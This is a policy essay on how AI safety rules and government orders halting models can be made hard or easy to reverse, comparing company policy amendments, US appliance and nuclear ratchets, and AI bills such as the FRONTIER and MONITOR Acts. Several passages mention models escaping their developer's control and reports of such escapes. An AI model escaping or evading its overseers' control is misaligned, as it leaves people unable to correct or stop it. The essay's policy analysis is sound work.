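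This suggests checking how often an AI company has revised its policy, as well as reading the amendment clause. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Some strengthened outside control. One from April 2026 let the trust approve or reject the company's choice of outside reviewers. But a company that changes its policy every few weeks gets used to changing it, and nobody should expect a sentence in the current version to survive for years.

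### Two legal ratchets

A rule can also be easy to change in one direction and hard to change in the other. American law has one such ratchet that protects strict standards and another that protects existing permissions.

The first covers household appliances. Since 1987, federal law has forbidden the Energy Department to replace an efficiency standard with one that lets a product use more energy. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration published a standard that raised the minimum efficiency of central air conditioners by 30%. The Bush administration tried to replace it with a 20% increase, but an appeals court ruled in 2004 that the ban on weakening the standard had applied since its publication, years before manufacturers had to comply.

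The department later found a way around the ban on weakening efficiency standards. In 2020 it created a separate class for dishwashers that finish a normal cycle within an hour, and temporarily set no efficiency limit for that class. It could argue that it had not weakened the existing standard, because the standard no longer covered those dishwashers. The next administration abolished the class, and in 2024 an appeals court found that the administration had not justified doing so.

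The ratchet also doesn't bind Congress. In May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several efficiency rules, including one for gas-fired tankless water heaters. Congress had passed them by simple majority under a law that lets it cancel recent regulations. That law also forbids an agency to reissue a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorises it, so these rules will be hard to restore. The Energy Department proposed to repeal or weaken many other standards the same month, and challengers will probably cite the 1987 law.

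The nuclear "backfit" rule, by contrast, makes it harder to add safety requirements. To impose a new one on a plant it has already licensed, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must normally show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. It doesn't have to weigh costs if the change is necessary for adequate protection or if the plant is breaking an existing requirement. A court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it could have let the commission consider costs even for adequate protection.

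After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended requiring filters on the emergency vents of about thirty American reactors with similar containment designs. The staff conceded that the benefits they could quantify did not cover the costs, and the commissioners never imposed the requirement. That decision may have been right, but it shows that the side asking for a change loses when the evidence is incomplete. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its regulations within eighteen months and to set strict conditions for demanding design changes once construction has begun. This would give plants under construction some of the protection against new requirements that finished plants already have.

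| Ratchet | What it makes harder | Error it guards against | Error it keeps in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance efficiency | Weakening a standard | Giving in to pressure from industry | A standard that was too strict |
| Nuclear backfit | Adding a requirement to a licensed plant | Costly demands with little benefit | A licence that was too lenient |

Reactor owners have a case for protection because they may have spent billions of dollars on a design the regulator approved and may run the reactor for sixty years. An AI developer can add a new safeguard to a hosted model in days and usually replaces the model within months. A backfit rule for AI would therefore protect a much smaller investment, even though the danger may be much larger.

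Under a ratchet, AI safeguards can be strengthened but never weakened, so people who know this will write weaker ones to begin with. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. A company under a strict ratchet might also refuse to try an uncertain safeguard, because it could not remove the safeguard if it failed.

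### Locking in rules early

The best time to write a safety rule may be before a company has a finished model waiting, when it can think about which dangers should stop a release without knowing what the rule will cost. Once it has spent heavily on a model and promised it to customers, its managers have many reasons to find the same dangers acceptable. Supporters of binding rules often compare them to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind.

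Early rules can also change behaviour before they bind anyone. Karnofsky believes Anthropic became much better at resisting jailbreaks because its old policy required it. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers, and many departments that had other plans cooperated. He is less sure the effort was worthwhile, but the company probably would not have made it without the policy.

On the other hand, people write the earliest rules when they know least. Anthropic's old policy heavily emphasized protecting model weights, and Karnofsky worries that this drew staff away from many small improvements that would have made the company more secure overall. Employees who consider a rule unreasonable can also follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and their resentment can spread to safety work in general.

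Suppose that with an easy amendment process, a company would correct a mistaken rule 90% of the time but would also drop a sound one 40% of the time because it had become expensive. If nobody can change the rule, it survives whether it is sound or mistaken. A selective process, which requires the company to show what it has learned, might correct 70% of mistaken rules and drop only 10% of sound ones. The table gives the chance of ending up with the right rule in each case.

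| Chance that the original rule is mistaken | Easy to change | Impossible to change | Selective process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 90% | 88% |
| 30% | 69% | 70% | 84% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 80% |

Locking the rule in beats easy amendment as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 31%. For something as new as AI safety, many detailed requirements, such as the number of tests a model must pass, probably have a higher chance of being wrong than that. Some procedural rules are likely to have a much lower one. For example, it is hard to think of a discovery about AI that would make it wise to let a product manager approve a release alone. A company could therefore lock in who decides and who bears the burden of proof, and leave the technical tests easier to change.

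The table gives both errors equal weight. The case for locking in rules is stronger if losing a sound rule could lead to a catastrophe, while keeping a mistaken one only delays a product. But an outdated safety rule can be dangerous too, for example if it keeps security staff working on last year's threat.

Karnofsky writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", which is the aim of the selective process. That sentence would not work as a rule in a charter, because the people who want a change will always think their reasons are good. Expiry dates, waiting periods and published reasons are ways to try to get the same result by procedure.

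### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider a rule, but it also means the rule ends if nobody acts. Congress passed the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit. The ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did nothing, although several polls found that most Americans wanted to extend it. A safety policy with an expiry date could lapse in the same way if a company was too busy to renew it.

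It would be better to put the expiry date on the protection against amendment and keep the rule itself. The US Constitution did this with one of its worst compromises. It barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment of that clause until the same year. The end of the protection did not itself ban the imports, but it left Congress free to ban them by ordinary vote. Congress passed a ban in time for it to take effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

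An AI company could similarly require a unanimous board vote to weaken its pause commitment during the first two years, and a simple majority afterwards. The commitment would continue unless the board voted to change it. This protects the rule during the period its drafters can foresee, without requiring them to be right about what comes later.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period of sixty days between publishing a change and applying it would give people who relied on the old rule time to object, and let employees, customers and outside researchers find problems the board had missed. It would also make it harder to rewrite a rule for the sake of one decision. To prevent that entirely, the old rule should continue to apply to any model the company has already begun to assess and to any pause already in progress.

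The delay should not apply to stronger safeguards, because a company that discovers a danger needs to act immediately. But it can be hard to tell which changes count as stronger. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to pause but introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. GovAI's first reaction was negative, and its view became more positive as it studied the details. If a company can bundle changes, it can call almost any package an improvement. The rule should therefore let stronger measures take effect at once and delay each weaker one separately.

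### Published reasons

Requiring reasons is the least burdensome safeguard, and it seems to affect behaviour. Karnofsky reports that after Anthropic published a description of its safeguards in 2025, staff who proposed a change often heard that the company would have to explain it in the next update. He thinks this discouraged changes that would have increased risk, without preventing any particular one. Anthropic also keeps a public archive of its former safety goals, which readers can use to check whether the company quietly made a goal easier. For example, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the original wording and deadline of a goal to find jailbreaks more effectively than outside testers do, and records that the company met it in October, almost three months early.

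Publishing reasons doesn't stop a change that the board already supports. Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length, and the policy still changed the same day. In the cases on agencies that change course, judges could send back a badly explained decision and ask what had happened to people who relied on the old one. Nobody has that power over a company's voluntary policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have it if Anthropic had to get the trust's approval, not just consult it, before weakening the policy.

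These safeguards might not have saved the promise to pause. The board was unanimous, the trust might well have agreed, and after sixty days the company would still have faced the same rivals. But critics could have questioned the directors before the vote was final, and the trust could have asked for a narrower change, such as replacing the ambiguous thresholds while keeping a duty to pause in the clearest cases.

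## What current AI laws and bills say about reversal

A statute is harder to reverse than a voluntary safety policy because only a legislature can rewrite it, while a company's board can rewrite its own policy at any time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on advanced AI before the US Congress in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would let the government block dangerous models and would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, the department that suspended Claude Fable 5.

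An earlier version of Trahan's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out a full procedure for stopping a model and letting it return. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced that version in July but has not formally joined the revised one. The July text would have barred states from setting their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

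### Who can stop a model, and on what finding

| Measure | Who can stop a model | On what finding | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | A recall is "necessary and appropriate" | The model stays available |
| US release framework (unpublished) | The administration, in practice | Not public | Officially, the developer may release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security Department | The system could cause catastrophic harm | The model stays available |
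| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | The model stays available |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | None needed, because a release requires approval | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger before release, or "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | A model that meets government standards can go out |

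These laws and bills differ more in the findings they require than in who makes the decision. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the targets as systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm. If capability is enough, GPT-6 Astra might have qualified on the day of its release, regardless of its safeguards, because OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as critical.

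The July FRONTIER Act requires more. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving help with a weapon when that help isn't publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The risk must also be "present or impending", though nobody has to have been hurt yet.

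Under this definition, help with a weapon counts only if it isn't publicly available, so in the dispute over Fable 5, Commerce would have had to address Anthropic's main point, that other public models could give the same help. Officials could have replied that a separate exclusion, for information already available in much the same form, doesn't count other AI models as a source. They could also have argued that a model of that ability without its safeguards was a different kind of danger. For either argument, they would have had to write down the facts.

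The July text would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that bypassed the procedure would be unenforceable. But the clause depends on the reason the official gives. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and an official who relied on a similar ground could argue that the clause did not apply.

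The same clause applies despite any other law that doesn't expressly refer to it. If Congress passed both this text and the Kill Switch Act without linking them, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue one. Companies would then litigate which department may stop a model while it kept running.

In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about an EU-wide risk. It may talk to the company first, and it can make the company's promises binding and close the case. A company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

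### How long a stop lasts and what ends it

| Measure | How long a stop lasts | Who must prove what | Who hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order (June 2026) | "Until further notice" | Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce | Courts, on narrow grounds only |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 45 days, then renewable terms of up to 90 | Commerce must support the first order and make a new finding for each term | A Commerce hearing, then the federal district court in Washington |
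| EU AI Act | Article 93 sets no limit | Article 93 sets no test for a return | The EU's General Court |

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to allow for it. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. A longer stop requires a final order, which must include a written finding and its factual basis and lapses after 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

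The model therefore comes back unless the government keeps making its case. This protects well against a restriction staying in force because a false alarm was forgotten, and it would have reversed the position Anthropic was in after 12 June. But a dangerous model could also return because the department was short of staff or distracted. A Secretary who missed the 45-day limit by a day could not simply start again.

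Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any repair that would be enough to end it. The Secretary must rescind the order once the developer meets the criteria or the danger has passed. A developer can apply for rescission at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. These rules would prevent the kind of bargaining that preceded Fable 5's return, because the Secretary could not lawfully require promises about future models unless they related to the danger from the model under the order.

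At a hearing on a provisional order, Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill doesn't define "adequate". It also doesn't assign the burden of proof when a developer applies to end an order early. There is no penalty for missing the 14-day deadline, so a Secretary who ignored an application could keep a model offline until the order lapsed.

Two other details could weaken the procedure. Before making a finding, Commerce must apply any methods it has published for assessing this kind of danger, which gives it a reason to publish less. It must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not provisional orders, so customers could lose a model for 45 days without an official explanation, although Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

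An order also covers fine-tuned versions of the suspended model, so a developer can't avoid the suspension by adjusting the model slightly and renaming it. But a repaired version is usually a fine-tuned version too, and it would stay suspended until the Secretary acted. The bill lets the Secretary limit an order to some uses, users or stages of development. An order could exempt testing and repair, as the order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX exempted test flights, but the bill leaves this to the Secretary's discretion.

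Only the developer can request a hearing or apply to end the order. Customers such as Legion LegalTech cannot, nor can people who fear the model's return. The Secretary alone decides whether to stop a model and whether to let it restart. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would presumably have more expertise, but the Under Secretary cannot veto the decision.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have said much less about restarting a halted model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" but gives no time limit, burden of proof or route of appeal. According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency power would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. During those 18 months,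 the Secretary could halt a model before the government had standards for judging whether it was safe enough to return. An interim rule on restarting would fill this gap, and the drafters could copy one from the July FRONTIER Act.

### When silence keeps a model off the market

MONITOR would require approval before anyone releases an advanced model. Under FRONTIER, a developer may release a model unless the government steps in. If the regulator makes no decision because it lacks staff, the tests are inconclusive or the officials disagree, the model can't be released under MONITOR but can be under FRONTIER. When the regulator does decide, it might make the same decision under either rule, given the same evidence and equal care.

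Suppose developers want to release 100 models, five of which are dangerous. The regulator has time to examine only 60, chosen at random, and judges those correctly. Of the other 40, about two are dangerous and 38 are safe. All 40 stay off the market if release requires approval, but all are released if the regulator only has the power to block. In the earlier example, a dangerous model did 99 times as much harm as a safe one did good. At that ratio, requiring approval loses 38 units of benefit, while relying on the power to block allows 198 units of harm. If the ratio were only ten, the power to block would be better, because it would allow just 20 units of harm. The two rules break even at a ratio of 19.

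The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest for the few models that could do enormous damage, and weak for everything else. The case is weaker still if regulators can identify the most dangerous models and examine them first. If all five dangerous models were among the 60 examined, regulators with a power to block could stop all five, while an approval rule would still hold back 40 safe models. Adding examiners would help most under either rule. If the regulator could examine all 100 models, both rules would have the same result in this example.

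Legislators can also combine the two defaults, as the FDA does for new drugs. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI law could similarly let a developer give a model to a limited group 30 days after applying, unless the regulator objects, and require approval for general release or for publishing the weights. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies a version of the first default to a company's own use of a model.

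The United States may already have something close to an approval rule in practice, though no statute establishes one. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) says the June order lets developers opt for a federal review. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases on criteria it has not specified. Hashim and colleagues likewise think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration does now.

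The Center for American Progress, a think tank, notes that the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for these reviews in early August and declined to publish it. Whatever the framework contains, this arrangement works poorly for reversal, because a developer that officials have asked to hold back a model can't tell which test it failed and has no formal refusal to appeal. The developer is free to release the model anyway, but after June few companies would risk the consequences. In an August letter, U.S. Senator Schiff and four colleagues asked the administration for its standards and legal authority, with an unclassified answer due within 30 days.

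### Making the government go to court

In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposed framework for blocking or reversing releases, and in October it proposed that California go to court to block a model. California's existing law on advanced AI, SB 53, relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and fines.

If the state must go to court before stopping a model, it has to present its evidence to a judge who has no stake in the outcome. The state then bears the burden of proof, and an official can't suspend a model on a competitor's word alone. The drawback is delay, though it need not be long. Under California's ordinary rules, a judge can grant a temporary order without a full hearing in an urgent case, and must then usually hold one within 15 days, or 22 for good cause. This seems a good compromise for a danger that builds up over weeks, but to stop an attack that could happen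 tonight, the state would need a judge who was available, understood the evidence and was willing to act on it within hours.

A court-first rule also lets a release go ahead unless the state sues. A state with few AI specialists may never bring a case, and if it did, it would face some of the best-funded companies in the world.

Critics judged Anthropic's federal ideas more harshly. Politico published a leaked discussion draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and "arguably makes it legally *harder*" to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an official can now stop a model with an unexplained letter, and almost any fair procedure would make stopping one harder. The draft's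 merit depends on how much harder it makes this, and whether it also makes a mistaken stop easier to correct. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out, and the company does have a motive to want a high threshold, since it lost its best product for eighteen days.

### A false alarm ten days after release

A hypothetical case shows how much the default matters. A company releases a hosted model on day 0. On day 10, an outside laboratory's test suggests that the model gives novices serious new help in making a nerve agent. On day 40, a second laboratory finds that the first graded the answers incorrectly and that the model is no more useful than a textbook.

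Under the July FRONTIER Act, stopping the model takes four steps. The laboratory, if it is the developer's licensed verifier, tells the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the risk is imminent. The Secretary then consults the Under Secretary, makes a preliminary judgment with a note on why there is no time for notice, and serves the order. All of this could happen on day 10.

To restart the model, the developer applies on day 40 with the corrected results, and the Secretary must answer by day 54. If the Secretary accepts the correction, the model will have been offline for at most 44 days, including 14 after everybody could have known about the mistake.

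The developer can also request a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and Commerce then has 30 days to rule. A developer that applies at once could get its ruling by day 40, just before the error is discovered, and lose. One that waits until day 20 might get a ruling as late as day 50, with the new evidence included. The right to apply again on new facts therefore matters more here than a quick hearing.

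The July text bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until Commerce issues a final one, except for a claim that the procedure itself is unconstitutional. If Commerce let the provisional order lapse on day 55 and never issued a final one, no court would ever consider whether the evidence had been good enough.

For the MONITOR Act, the count depends on what happens to a model that is already approved. Suppose the regulator can revoke the approval on day 10, and the developer must then regain it through a 60-day review.

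| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Approval rule like MONITOR's |
|---|---|---|
| What the first release needs | A published report on the model | Approval |
| Steps to stop | Referral, consultation, judgment, service | Revocation |
| Day the model stops | 10 | 10 |
| Steps to restart | Application, written decision | New application, review, approval |
| Day the model returns | 54 at the latest | 100 |
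| If the regulator never answers | Day 55, or day 120 if a final order came on day 30 | Never |

The 60 days are only an assumption, and a sensible regulator would act faster if the only reason for the revocation no longer held. A drafter could guarantee faster restoration by adding that a revoked approval takes effect again if the regulator withdraws its finding or fails to renew it. The first release would still need strict approval, but correcting a later false alarm would not be as hard as applying for a new approval.

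If the day-10 finding had been right, the comparison would favor the approval rule, which keeps the model offline however long the regulator takes. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the model returns on day 55 unless the Secretary has completed a written finding. Forty-five days should be enough for that if the department has competent testers, but the bill's default makes the public depend on the department finishing in time.

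### What companies, civil libertarians and safety groups object to

The July FRONTIER Act largely addresses Anthropic's June complaint about recalls over narrow jailbreaks by requiring an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. A capability test like the Kill Switch Act's addresses it only if officials use the test with restraint. Representative Ted Lieu's office quotes him as wanting "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. A process for turning them back on would reassure companies more than another promise that officials will be careful.

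Another objection is that the necessary tests do not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised it against OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, whose severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depend on methods that nobody has yet developed. The objection is strongest against an approval rule. If no accepted test can show that a model is safe, the regulator must either refuse every model or approve some on weak evidence. A regulator with the power to block can at least base its decision on an actual incident. Supporters of approval can fairly reply that not knowing whether a model is dangerous is hardly a reason to release it. But that is an argument for a pause, and they should specify what would end the pause.

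Civil libertarians object in principle to requiring government approval. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that restricting the release of open models, or access to hosted ones, would be an administrative "prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove there that they could ban the film. If judges applied that rule to AI models, Anthropic's court-first idea would fit it well. The July FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary review would be hard to defend, and an approval rule without deadlines would be even harder to defend.

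The counterargument is that a model can do things a film can't. Code that breaks into a hospital's computers is more like a tool than an opinion, and according to the same analysis, the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably doesn't cover a model's weights. The legal question is still open, so a legislator who wanted a stop to survive a challenge would be wise to include a short deadline for bringing it before a judge. This would add little risk as long as the model stayed offline in the meantime.

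The Institute for Law & AI objects on grounds of fairness that even if the Fable 5 controls were justified, the government had to improvise them from laws not written for AI, with no due process for the company. It wants legislation for this reason. Companies and safety groups have more in common on this point than their public arguments suggest, because an improvised power is unpredictable for developers and easy for courts to strike down when it is needed.

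Safety advocates mostly think the bills do too little. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), signatories including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports call for binding government standards, mandatory independent testing before release, and the right of states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal standards. This matters for a reversal rule because a standard would define in advance what counts as a reason to withdraw a model. Without one, the Secretary has to decide case by case how much danger is too much, and the developer has to guess what the Secretary will decide.

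A LessWrong commenter pointed out in *Congress moves at tech pace* that the July text requires a developer to report within 72 hours any model that escapes its control, even if it does no harm, but lets the government act only on very large dangers. Officials could therefore receive dozens of reports of small escapes without any power to respond. This gap is smaller than it looks, because the test for an emergency order is the risk of a catastrophe, and a run of harmless escapes could be good evidence of that risk. But a Secretary who wanted to avoid a fight with a large company could treat each escape as too small to count. An intermediate power, such as ordering tests within two weeks of a reported escape, would let officials use the reports without taking the model offline.

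Others were more willing to accept the July bill as it stood. Leicht, who had criticised proposals to halt AI progress, called it "a good bill", according to Capitol Releases, a collection of congressional press releases. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought it meaningfully better than the previous draft.

The remaining dispute is over how much power states should have. Senate negotiators discussed a draft in September that would have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies have reason to worry about letting each state decide. If ten states could each suspend a model, and each independently had a 5% chance of suspending a safe one by mistake, a safe model would have a 40% chance of being suspended in at least one state. A company that couldn't keep out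 users in just that state, as Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users in June, might have to withdraw the model everywhere. But if only a federal regulator could decide, and it was slow or too close to the industry, any danger it missed would affect the whole country. Congress could let states stop a model for a short fixed period and require a federal decision before that period ends, so that one state could prompt a federal decision but couldn't keep the model offline alone.
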